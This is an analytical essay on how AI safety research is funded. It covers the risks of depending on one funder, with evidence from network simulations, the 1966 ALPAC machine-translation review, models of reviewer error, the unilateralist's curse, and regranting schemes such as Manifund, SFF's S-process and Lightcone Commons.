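Funders who examine the evidence carefully can still make the same mistake if they all see the same misleading result. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study this problem among scientists. A common example is research on stomach ulcers. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, but it later returned, and researchers identified the bacterium Helicobacter pylori as the main cause. In the usual account, doctors abandoned the idea because of a large study by the gastroenterologist Palmer, which suggested that no bacteria could be found in the human stomach. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*,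 re-examined that account by analysing the literature from the decade before Palmer's study. If the idea was already losing support by then, the study explains less of why doctors abandoned it.

The simplest version of Zollman's 2007 model compares an old method that works 50% of the time with a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The researchers in the model know the old method's success rate but aren't sure whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse.

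1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better.
2. In each round, each researcher tries whichever method seems better to them 1,000 times.
3. They look at their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
4. The simulation stops when everyone uses the old method or everyone is almost certain that the new one is better.

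Trials of the old method produce no data about the new one, so if a run of bad luck persuades everyone to abandon the new method, nobody will discover the mistake. This is more likely when every researcher sees every result. If the researchers sit in a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, bad results spread slowly, and some researchers keep testing the new method long enough to get better data.

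Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that a community can keep pursuing both ideas either by limiting the information its members share or by starting with members who hold extreme beliefs. If it does both, the disagreement never ends and the group fails to settle on the truth. He concluded that a community needs diversity only temporarily.

The advantage of sharing less depended heavily on the model's settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the 2007 model at least 10,000 times for each of many combinations of settings. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, raising the new method's success rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage to less than 2 percentage points. At 52.5% or more, the advantage disappeared. The advantage also shrank as the community grew. With 100 researchers and the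 original success rates, the ring reached the right answer 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Limiting communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite related simulations in which researchers sometimes tried the method they thought was worse. When researchers did this often enough, the connected groups outperformed the rings, although this effect also faded as the choice became easier.

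AI safety grantmaking seems to meet some of these conditions. A small number of grantmakers choose among research lines whose results arrive slowly and are hard to compare. When they all stop funding a line, most of the evidence about it stops coming too. But Rosenstock and colleagues caution that the models leave out so much that nobody can say with confidence which real communities they describe. An important difference is that the simulated researchers share their data, whereas a funder often learns only that another funder has refused.

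The simulations are therefore a poor argument for keeping funders ignorant of one another's findings. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that, when good data are scarce, it is better for some stubborn or curious people to keep testing the less popular option. They also found that the need for a period of diversity held across the models they discussed. For funders, this would mean someone keeps paying for a doubtful line of research until there is enough evidence to judge it, at the risk of prolonging bad work.

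### One review for three agencies

In the 1960s, several funders of American machine translation research relied on one judgement. Since the mid-1950s, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had paid for attempts to translate foreign texts, mostly Russian, by computer. By 1964 they were worried about the lack of progress, and they jointly asked the National Academy of Sciences for one expert committee, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The NSF paid $19,000 of the committee's cost, and the CIA and an Air Force research centre paid $20,000 each.

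ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that machines could not yet produce useful translations of general scientific text without human editing, and would not do so soon. It also found little need for machine translation, because the United States had more translators than it was using. The committee recommended funding for tools to help human translators and for basic research on language.

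Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC*, a history of the ALPAC report, that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. According to Hutchins, it also persuaded other scientists and the public that machine translation was hopeless, so for years researchers were almost ashamed to be interested in it. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, describes the "virtual elimination" of government support.

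But much of the decline came earlier. Hutchins notes that projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and one at Harvard in 1964. The CIA's money for Georgetown University, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, ran out in March 1963, a year before the committee first met. ALPAC's figures also show that Air Force spending fell from $2,045,000 in 1964 to $680,000 in 1965. That drop may only reflect an unusually high 1964, since the Air Force had spent just $561,000 in 1962 and $600,000 in 1963.

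At least some of the agencies were still interested before the report. The NSF made new grants of $294,000 to the University of Chicago and $244,000 to Wayne State University in mid-1965, and the Navy's spending held steady at $150,000.

Not everyone stopped afterwards. According to Hutchins, work continued at Wayne State until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The Air Force centre that had helped pay for the committee was funding machine translation again by October 1970. *Optimization of SYSTRAN System*, by Toma, Kozilik and Perwin, records that the centre's contract for work on SYSTRAN, a Russian–English system, began that month. The centre had a practical use for rough translations and evidently didn't feel bound by the committee's general verdict.

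ALPAC therefore explains the depth and length of the collapse better than it explains the beginning. The sponsors asked for the review because they were already disappointed, and some would probably have cut their spending without it. The report gave them all the same reason to cut at the same time, and it made the subject disreputable to potential replacements.

The committee was also right about a good deal. Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and did not seem to justify the money. Troike thought the committee's conclusion was not strictly justified, since scientists at two laboratories had chosen machine translation over human translation when offered both. But he called the cut timely, because the existing programmes had already done most of what was then possible. Three separate reviews of the 1966 systems might well have reached similar conclusions.

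They might have disagreed about the future. The committee considered only what American government agencies needed, which was mostly to read Russian documents. Hutchins faults it for overlooking the needs of business and industry in an increasingly global economy. He also faults it for comparing general-purpose systems, some still experimental, with a 1954 demonstration built to translate a small set of chosen sentences. A reviewer for a different kind of funder could have asked a different question and found a reason to continue.

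Before the ALPAC report was published, some scientists feared that agencies reading it in isolation would stop funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as well as machine translation. Because of this concern, the chairman of another Academy committee passed on a statement from ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, in July 1966. Pierce proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics at four or five centres. By comparison, Pedtke (1997) estimates that the US government spent about $13 million on machine translation from 1956 to 1965.

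Machine translation research survived partly because it could find funders other than the American agencies. The German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978, and work in Europe and Japan kept advancing while the United States fell behind.

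## What a wider funder base gains and costs

Siemens could revive the Texas translation project because it didn't need approval from the American agencies that had lost interest. AI safety research would be better protected from a funder's loss of interest if several funders could each afford to support a line of research and were willing to disagree about it. But those funders would also keep some lines of research going that ought to end, and each decision would take more of the scarce time of the field's grantmaking staff.

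### What one funder misses

A large grantmaker can recognise a change in the field and still react late. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and in 2025 it was still catching up. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already funding some of this work. By Manifund's figures, that fund gave less than 4% as much as Coefficient in 2025, so it can't have filled much of the gap, but it did give some technical groups another place to apply.

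Good Ventures is also the wrong funder for some groups. Coefficient says that a policy group's funders affect its influence, so conservative groups working on AI policy benefit from identifiably right-of-centre donors, and groups working on European policy benefit from European donors. This matters less for technical research, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who funded it.

Lewars also thinks a grantmaker that assesses $100 million grants will rarely be good at assessing $100,000 ones, which need faster decisions and a different tolerance for risk. He argues that funders deciding at different times would give a group more than one chance at funding before its money runs out. He has also sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. If that is common, a dominant funder can narrow research without rejecting any proposals, because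 groups won't propose work they expect it to dislike.

Lewars also doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, so money given only to the largest ones might go unspent. Manifund expects Coefficient's AI safety giving to grow 2.4 times in 2026, which exceeds his limit, but his limit was for whole organisations, and the 2026 figure includes commitments for later years.

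Coefficient says it can typically recommend to other donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the least valuable ones Good Ventures still makes. It doesn't publish the calculation. Part of the multiple may come from grantees that limit how much they take from Good Ventures. Suppose a group's work is v times as valuable per dollar as a marginal grant, and each outside dollar lets the group accept one more dollar from Good Ventures. The outside dollar produces v directly, and moving a Good Ventures dollar from a marginal grant to the group adds v − 1. The total is 2v − 1, so work only 1.5 to 3 times as valuable as a marginal grant would produce a multiple of two to five.

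One of SFF's recommenders separately guessed in 2024 that groups in areas Good Ventures had left or would not fund could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He also guessed that these groups had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get funded.

All of these people have a stake in the question. Coefficient and Lewars both advise the donors they are trying to attract, and the SFF recommender was choosing grants for the kind of group he thought neglected. Both numerical estimates were made before other funders' giving grew rapidly in 2026. The first outside donors can fill the best gaps, so later ones should expect a smaller multiple.

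### Two kinds of mistake

A funder deciding whether to keep supporting a line of research can end a good one or continue a bad one. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's structure affects the balance between these mistakes. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead if either of two independent firms approves it, while in a "hierarchy" a lower bureau and a higher one must both approve it. If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p².

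The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. The two structures give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the polyarchy is better if projects with split reviews are worth doing on average. If good and bad projects are equally common, and a good one gains as much as a bad one loses, the polyarchy does better when a reviewer is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one.

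The same reasoning extends to more reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the probability that at least k of n reviewers approve:

P(approved) = sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers from n. For at least two approvals out of three, the formula becomes 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

Suppose half of all research lines are good and three funders judge each line independently. Each funder drops 30% of the good lines and keeps 20% of the bad ones. The table also shows what these mistakes cost, using the earlier example's invented figures of $6 million to rebuild a team after a mistaken stop and $3 million for a wasted year.

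| What the line needs to survive | Good lines ended | Bad lines kept | Average loss per line, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only funder's support | 30% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Any one of three funders | 2.7% | 48.8% | 0.81 |
| Any two of three funders | 21.6% | 10.4% | 0.80 |
| All three funders | 65.7% | 0.8% | 1.98 |

With three funders, the average loss falls by about a third whether a research line needs one supporter or two to continue. If it needs only one, almost no good lines end, but nearly half of the bad ones survive. If it needs two, most of the bad lines end, but so do more than a fifth of the good ones. The two rules have almost the same average loss here because ending a good line counts as twice the loss of keeping a bad one. Requiring one supporter would be better if lines were harder to rebuild, and requiring two would be better if they were easier to rebuild.

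Funders' error rates may also change when other funders appear. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers can choose how promising a project must look before they approve it. Independent firms (the polyarchy) set a higher bar than bureaus (the hierarchy), because nobody rechecked their approvals and other firms had already rejected some of the projects they saw. In one worked case with these adjusted bars, the polyarchy did better when fewer than half of the projects were good, whereas with fixed error rates a poorer supply of projects had favoured the hierarchy.

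A field with many funders therefore need not be lenient. But if every funder raises its standards, each will also drop good lines of research more often, which offsets some of the protection that the extra funders provide.

More funders also mean more reviewing. In the example, a group that applies to one funder at a time and stops at the first approval needs 1.4 reviews on average if its work is good and 2.4 if it is bad. A committee in which all three funders examine every line of research needs three reviews per line. Renewals at Coefficient are already delayed by a lack of staff. If new funders hire from the same small group of experienced grantmakers, as Lewars fears they might, the field could end up reviewing fewer lines. He thinks new funders could recruit capable people from outside the effective altruism community. That seems right for managing grants, but fewer outsiders will be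 able to judge whether a line of alignment research is worth funding for another year.

### When no funder can pay alone

One funder's approval can sustain a line of research only if that funder can pay for a working group. If each of the three funders can pay at most half of the cost, two must agree, and the chance of ending the research by mistake rises from 2.7% to 21.6%. If each can pay only a third and the group can't shrink, all three must agree, and the chance rises to 65.7%, more than twice as high as with one large funder. Splitting a large funder into three small ones could therefore leave good research less secure.

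AI safety has one very large grantmaker and many smaller ones, so a more realistic case is a research line that can survive on either the large funder alone or two small funders together. With the same error rates, a good line ends only if the large funder and at least one of the small ones drop it, which happens 15.3% of the time. A bad line survives 23.2% of the time. Compared with a single funder, this arrangement roughly halves the mistaken endings and keeps slightly more bad work. The average loss is $0.81 million, as low as with three large funders.

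Smaller funders can therefore do a lot of good without matching Coefficient's size, as long as together they can cover a group's costs. Many pairs of funders on Manifund's list could cover the $3 million line. Redwood Research's funding is much harder to replace, because its latest grant is worth more than $35 million a year. That is 14% of the OpenAI Foundation's expected giving in 2026 and 35% of Macroscopic's. Both could afford it in principle, but a funder would need unusual confidence to put a third of its budget into one laboratory.

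A large group could prepare for this by planning a smaller version of itself. If one line of research at a $35 million laboratory could continue with eight people and $3 million a year, far more funders could save that line, even though none of them could save the whole laboratory.

### The unilateralist's curse

Letting any one funder approve a project is riskier when the project could do active harm than when it could only waste money. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of well-meaning people, each able to start a project alone. Each person's estimate of the project's value contains a random error, so a harmful project goes ahead if even one person overestimates it enough to think it is good. The paper's clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought rabbits to Australia in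 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

If V is the project's true value and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that at least one of N people goes ahead is:

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the project is harmful by one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error. A single funder would support it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one funder supports it is 40% with three independent funders and about 50% with four.

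Lewars calls this objection real and serious, but thinks it is a reason to have a handful of large professional funders, not just one. He expects fewer than fifteen organisations to reach that size, and says they would be safer than hundreds. The formula supports him only for very harmful projects. If a project is harmful by two standard deviations, the chance that at least one of fifteen independent funders supports it is 29%, compared with 90% for a hundred funders. At one standard deviation, the chance with fifteen is already 93%, so his case for fifteen depends mostly on the funders talking to one another.

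Most of the research lines that funders drop probably carry little risk of such harm. A second funder that continues a line of theory that leads nowhere wastes money and some researchers' time. The curse matters more for work such as finding new ways to remove a model's safeguards, where publication can't be undone. A funder's refusal to support that kind of work may be a warning about safety, so a second funder should find out why the first refused.

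Bostrom and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which any one person can spoil a project that needs everyone. A research group that can't survive without all three of its funders has this problem. The most pessimistic funder decides whether the group continues, so good lines of research end too often.

They suggest a correction that people can apply without communicating. Before acting, each person should ask what the project is probably worth if everyone else disagrees. In their example, the project's true value and each person's error in estimating it follow the same standard bell curve. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. By the same reasoning, a funder whose departure alone would close a group should be slower to leave, because its judgement decides the outcome only if the other funders still think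 the work is worth paying for.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour their advice, because people who defied their contemporaries often brought progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also suggest that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, and that the curse partly corrected this bias.

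### What comparing notes does

Lewars responds to the curse by arguing that funders who compare notes are hardly acting alone, and that a single funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. But comparing notes can also lead funders to exit together. If the three funders in the example follow one shared judgement half the time, and any one of them can sustain a line, mistaken endings rise to 16%, as in the earlier model of joint exits, while the share of bad lines kept falls from 49% to 34%. The average loss rises from $0.81 million to $1.01 million, which cancels about half the benefit of having three funders.

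That calculation assumes the funders copy a verdict, which adds no information. If they share evidence instead, their joint judgement can be much better than any one funder's. Suppose each funder's impression of a line of research is its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, with the spread that produces the error rates above. If the funders average their impressions and set a bar that still keeps 20% of bad lines, they wrongly end only about 6% of good ones, compared with 30% for one funder. The average loss falls to $0.49 million, the lowest of any arrangement considered here.

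This is an upper limit because it assumes each funder knows something the others don't. If all three have read the same papers and consulted the same expert, they will make similar errors and averaging will barely help. Also, if they decide jointly, nobody will support a line of research that the group has wrongly dropped, so the evidence that might correct the mistake never appears, as in Zollman's simulations.

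Funders can get much of the benefit by sharing what they have learned about a line of research while keeping their decisions separate, as the members of the nuclear consortium do. Telling another funder that an experiment failed to replicate is much more useful than saying only that a grant was not renewed, which is the kind of message most likely to make funders withdraw together.

Funders can also consult each other more easily about ending support than about funding a new project. The opportunity to make a new grant may pass quickly, whereas a funder considering an exit usually knows the renewal date a year or more in advance and already has years of reports on the work.

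### Whether most groups can diversify

A group of organisations can diversify only if other funders give enough money. In late 2024 one sceptic argued that they weren't giving enough for the effective altruism community as a whole to do so. By his count, Open Philanthropy supplied $691 million of the community's funding in 2023, or about 89%. If organisations get all their money from the funders he counted, their average dependence on Open Philanthropy, weighted by budget, must also be about 89%. One organisation can reduce its own dependence, but only by taking other donors' money that would have gone elsewhere.

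The average is weighted by money, so it changes little when small groups diversify and much more when large ones do. He concluded that organisations should look for new donors, spend a little less and sometimes charge for their work, but mostly accept their dependence.

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on diversification. If the main funder supplies a share S of all the money, groups that get no more than half their income from it can account for at most 2(1 − S) of the field's spending, capped at 100%. The limit is 22% when S is 89%, 56% at Coefficient's 72% share of the AI safety money that Manifund lists for 2025, and 92% at the 54% share expected for 2026. The 89% figure covers many causes besides AI safety and leaves out the global health charity GiveWell, so the three shares don't form a trend. But the totals no longer imply that most AI safety groups can't diversify.

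The 92% would require every other funder to support the same groups as Coefficient, in equal amounts. They won't, partly because many want to fund work that Coefficient neglects. If half of the other funders' money goes to groups that Coefficient doesn't support, Coefficient will still supply an average of 70% of its grantees' income. A funder that wants both to support neglected work and to make Coefficient's grantees less dependent on Coefficient has to divide its money between the two aims.

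A group can also diversify by refusing money, but it then has to do less research. Consider a group with a $3 million annual budget that gets $2.25 million from its main funder and $750,000 from others. To reduce the main funder's share to half without finding new donors, it would have to shrink to $1.5 million a year. Its $1.5 million in reserves would then last 24 months after the main funder left, instead of eight. But the group would lose half of its research even if the funder never left.

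Some technical groups have found several funders while growing. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports 2025 commitments to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that planned to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30. FAR.AI's main supporters were Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum supports.

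FAR.AI says this range of funders will help it withstand changes in funding. But the announcement gives no amounts for individual funders, so it isn't clear whether the others could sustain the group without Coefficient. Coefficient has also funded CSET, so some of CSET's support may come from Coefficient too.

### What happened to other nonprofits that diversified

Researchers have studied for decades whether nonprofits with more varied income are financially healthier. *The impact of revenue diversification on nonprofit financial health* (Hung and Hager, 2019) combines the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. Hung and Hager also summarise the research for managers in *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, published in Nonprofit Quarterly. Diversification helped in some studies, made no difference in others and did harm in the rest. The results differ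 partly because researchers measured different things, including growth, volatility, assets and survival.

Varied income gives an organisation other options when one source fails, and more freedom from any single funder. But each source needs its own skills and administration, and a new one may cost more than it brings in at first. Donors may also give less if they think an organisation already has enough money. Hung and Hager think the arguments for and against diversifying income are about evenly balanced.

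Results vary widely between studies. Despard, Nafziger-Mayegun and colleagues (2017) found in *Does revenue diversification predict financial vulnerability among non-governmental organizations in sub-Saharan Africa* that organisations with four or more types of revenue were 87% less likely to be financially vulnerable than those with one. Some of this large difference may arise because well-run organisations find it easier to attract several kinds of income.

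Later studies of other kinds of organisation are less encouraging. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* finds that diversification harmed financial health among 11,335 American nonprofits from 2003 to 2020. *Revenue diversification or revenue concentration* finds a similar harm among 372 Chinese social enterprises, but that harm was more than offset once the researchers took total income into account.

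The results also depend on the state of the economy. In a 2025 dissertation, *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, Choi followed American nonprofits from 2004 to 2012. Choi counts Hung and Hager's meta-analysis, and one by Lu and colleagues, among the studies that found diversification makes income steadier. Choi found the same effect in normal times, but a weaker one during the Great Recession, when government grants, donations and fees fell together.

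Diversification steadied the income of arts and public-benefit nonprofits before the recession, but it stopped helping during the recession and made their income less stable afterwards. It made no significant difference to education, healthcare and human services organisations. This fits the expectation that diversification helps less when funders withdraw at the same time.

These studies are weaker evidence about AI safety than one might expect from their number, because most of them count types of income, such as grants, fees and investments. By that measure, a group funded equally by three foundations is as concentrated as a group funded by one. The studies also measure organisations' finances, which can improve even when an organisation drops a line of research.

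The NIH laboratories are a closer comparison. Those with several R01 grants kept their spending stable and did not lose more staff when one renewal was late, even though all the grants came from the same agency. Having several grants with different end dates can therefore give a laboratory some protection without a second funder. Coefficient could offer its grantees the same protection by splitting one large grant into two with different end dates. This would help a group through a slow renewal or the loss of one grant, but not if Coefficient decided to stop funding the whole line of research.

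## Regranting by people who decide independently

A funder with doubts about a research line can still support it indirectly, by regranting through people who believe in it. This adds judgements to a field without adding fortunes, but only if those people really do decide for themselves. Four questions help to establish whether they do:

1. Who supplies the money?
2. Who picks the regrantors?
3. Can the supplier veto a grant?
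4. Can the supplier take the budget back?

If the funder behind a regranting programme can veto grants, it can stop every regrantor from funding a research subject it dislikes. If it can't veto grants but can end the programme, regrantors can still fund that subject until their budgets run out.

### Individual budgets

In the simplest design, an organiser picks people who know the field, called regrantors, gives each of them a budget and pays the grants they choose. The FTX Future Fund did this in 2022, though its staff screened the regrantors' recommendations before paying. Its many regrantors could judge the same research line differently, but their money all came from one exchange, so they lost their budgets on the same day when FTX failed.

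Manifund has run a similar programme since 2023. It raises money from donors and invites the regrantors. Applicants post proposals publicly. A regrantor can fund all or part of a proposal and explain why, and other regrantors can add money. The money can arrive within days. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects from 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant. In the cycle that began in spring 2025, regrantors gave away $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. One gave $200,000 to the research group Forethought, and another $100,000 in bridge funding to Lyptus Research.

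The donors don't choose individual grants, but they can decline to pay for the next cycle. For 2026, *Who we'd like as regrantors* proposes giving regrantors $50,000 each if Manifund can raise $2 million, enough for 40 people. *Regranting in 2026* argues that regranting is easier to expand than a staffed foundation, which has to hire, train and manage its grantmakers. A regrantor who chooses well can get a larger budget next time.

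### Who paid for Timaeus

Four people gave the first $143,000 to Timaeus, which studies how a model's abilities form during training. According to *Why self fund your regranting*, the first was Evan Hubinger, a respected regrantor and alignment researcher at Anthropic. Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd then added money because of his support, so their decisions were not fully independent. A funder's refusal can similarly discourage others from giving.

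Soon afterwards, in a round covering the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $426,000 for Timaeus, and Lightspeed Grants recommended $29,400. The total was about three times what the regrantors had given, and all of it came from Jaan Tallinn. Hubinger and Kidd had explained their reasons publicly, which may have helped.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $276,000 for Timaeus, but $206,000 was a matching pledge that paid 75 cents for each outside dollar. Timaeus had to raise about $275,000 elsewhere to receive the full match. Regrantors paid for the start of Timaeus's work, one wealthy donor kept it running for about two years, and Coefficient Giving then funded a far larger effort at Resolution, which Timaeus had joined.

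Advocates of regranting picked this example because it went well. They also cite Neuronpedia, which began as a $2,500 proposal and became a tool that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study models' internals. Two successes among 201 projects are weak evidence about the average grant, and neither project was existing research that had lost its funder.

### The S-process

SFF uses a more elaborate design, the S-process, in which "S" stands for simulation. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. It works roughly like this:

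1. The funders agree on a group of recommenders, typically six.
2. For each applicant they assess, recommenders draw a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. In the 2021 version they set three things: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between.
3. The recommenders discuss the applicants they disagree about and revise their curves.
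4. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much money they would trust each one with.
5. An algorithm gives the recommenders turns. On each turn, $1,000 of a recommender's budget goes to whichever applicant that person now values most, counting what the applicant has already received from everyone.
6. The funders look at the result, make any final changes and decide whether to pay.

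Suppose two recommenders direct $2 million each and disagree about the $3 million research line from the earlier example, which has lost $2.25 million a year. The supporter values the first dollar to the line at 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $2.5 million. The sceptic values every dollar to the line at zero. Both value the first dollar to a group that tests models at 8 points, with the value of further dollars falling to zero at $4 million.

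At first, the supporter gives only to the line and the sceptic gives only to the testing group. Once each has spent $1 million, the supporter values another dollar to either applicant at 6 points, and puts about two thirds of the rest of their budget into the line. When both budgets run out, the line has $1.67 million and the testing group has $2.33 million.

The sceptic has helped the line. If the supporter's $2 million had been the only money, half would have gone to the testing group, leaving $1 million for the line. The table compares the result with other ways of combining the two opinions.

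| Arrangement | Grant to the line, $ million | Months of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|
| S-process, $2 million each | 1.67 | 8.9 |
| The two recommenders' values averaged | 1.25 | 6.7 |
| Both must want the grant | 0 | 0 |
| S-process, $1 million for the supporter and $3 million for the sceptic | 1.00 | 5.3 |

One strong supporter can therefore keep a line of research funded for a while, if the funders trust that person with enough money. The last row shows that funders can weaken a line without vetoing anything, by moving their money to a recommender who doesn't believe in it.

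SFF's real recommendations fit this pattern. In 2025 at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but it still came to $667,000. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into alignment, was recommended for $1,014,000, all but $12,000 of it from one track with three recommenders. But $994,000 of the total was a matching pledge, which required PIBBSS to raise the same amount from other donors, so its supporters at SFF couldn't secure its funding on their own.

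A supporter's job has also become harder. In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had $9.6 million to give, and no single recommender could find enough good projects to use it all. An applicant mostly had to convince one person that it was better than nothing. By 2026 there were more good projects than SFF could fully fund. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), the recommender Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he would gladly have seen his choices get far more than the round could pay. This was before the main round grew to $63 million; SFF had expected to give $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds.

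### Where the S-process falls short

Another recommender from the 2026 round describes practical problems in *SFF is very suboptimal*. One experienced colleague's curves at first gave no value to money beyond $1.7 million for any applicant. With a curve like that, even an enthusiast could not have covered the example line's full gap. The writer also complains that recommenders paid too little attention to how long applicants' reserves would last, and that nobody followed a group from one year to the next. Both problems matter most for a group that has just lost a funder.

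The organisation that runs the process replied that it had asked recommenders to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals. It also pointed to its faster speculation grants, having approved over $8 million of them in April and May. These grants partly address the complaint about speed, but not the one about continuity.

SFF's funders have a good deal of control because they pick the recommenders and always have the final say. Its managers have some control too. In a conversation that Austin Chen of Manifund published as *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026), Habryka said the managers had blocked speculation grants to advocacy groups. He thought this affected about 25 organisations and between $3 million and $10 million. He was preparing a rival platform at the time, but *SFF is very suboptimal* also mentions rules meant to limit the share of advocacy projects. Technical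 research is less exposed to such rules, but a regrantor who is independent of the funder can still depend on whoever processes the payments.

### Pooled funds run by specialists

Small donors can't take part in an S-process round, but they can give to a pooled fund, where a team of specialists reads applications and chooses the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund worked this way from 2017 until it closed in 2026. It made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000.

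No single donor controlled the fund's choices, though some gave much more than others. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed Grants together recommended giving it about $762,000, again from Tallinn. The fund's managers could disagree with SFF's recommenders, but both groups were partly spending Tallinn's money.

The fund closed because its identity was closely tied to the people running it, who were leaving. EA Funds, the programme that hosted it, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million and a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. He had earlier led AI grantmaking at Astralis, so even a new fund can rely on the judgement of someone who already made grants in the field. The new fund plans to publish quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026, but has not yet committed to response times.

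The new fund mostly makes grants below $150,000 to people starting something. It expects to give more than $300,000 only rarely and doesn't foresee any grants above about $1 million. It intends to leave established organisations to larger funders, so a laboratory that loses its main grant would be a poor fit. Two researchers who leave that laboratory to continue with the same questions would fit much better. A fund like this may therefore save a line of research by helping researchers continue it at a new organisation.

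### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's platform opened in summer 2026. Its announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, describes a version of the S-process in which several funders and their chosen evaluators work side by side. Each lists the order in which they would spend their money. When two funders want the same grant, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If Tallinn brings $10 million, Moskovitz brings $5 million and both want a group to get $300,000, Tallinn pays $200,000 and Moskovitz pays $100,000.

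This could make it easier to replace a departing funder. If Moskovitz withdraws before the round closes, the software recalculates everyone's grants, and Tallinn's money covers the missing $100,000 as long as he values funding the group more than the next alternative use of that money. The other funders can respond to any late change, and the round ends only when all of them approve. Funders then have two months to pay, and the platform bars anyone who doesn't. No funder or evaluator can block another's grant. The platform can decline to process a payment, but the funder can still send the money directly.

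The first round listed about $24.3 million: $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Moskovitz, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors, about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and small sums from two individuals. The effective number of funders was therefore about four, compared with three for the whole field in 2026.

The commitments are less independent than this number suggests. Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on $10 million from others. Without Moskovitz's $5 million, the others' pledges would total only $9.3 million at the amounts listed. If Moskovitz left, the round could lose $15 million unless someone gave more or Tallinn waived the condition.

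The judgements also overlap. At least three of the seven evaluators confirmed for the first round, Mowshowitz, Habryka and Nate Soares, had already been SFF recommenders, and a fourth, Caleb Parikh, ran both of the funds that contributed. Mowshowitz warns that large regranting bodies tend to be cautious and to make correlated mistakes, and he hopes the platform will do better. He has an interest in its success, since evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. Habryka picks most of the evaluators, but funders can bring their own, so a donor who believes in an unpopular line of research can have it assessed by someone who understands it.

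Habryka complained in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had discouraged such projects, based largely on its treatment of Lightspeed Grants. He had asked for money to develop and run the programme, not for money to regrant. After six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him that it would fund only his work on LessWrong. It had not asked what the programme would cost. He conceded that it wasn't crazy to leave the funding to Tallinn.

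Moskovitz also wanted more funders and expressed regret, but he did not give Open Philanthropy's reasons for refusing, so only Habryka's account of the refusal is public.

Later events support each position in part. In the second half of 2023, Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, slightly more than the $9.16 million from SFF's own process, so the method could clearly direct large sums. But the money came from Tallinn, and Lightspeed had not yet brought in the new large donors Habryka hoped for. That hope came closer to being met in 2026, when Moskovitz joined both SFF and Lightcone Commons.

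### Money the funder cannot take back

The table applies the four questions to each scheme.

| Scheme | Who supplies the money | Who picks the regrantors | Can the supplier veto a grant? | Can the supplier withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
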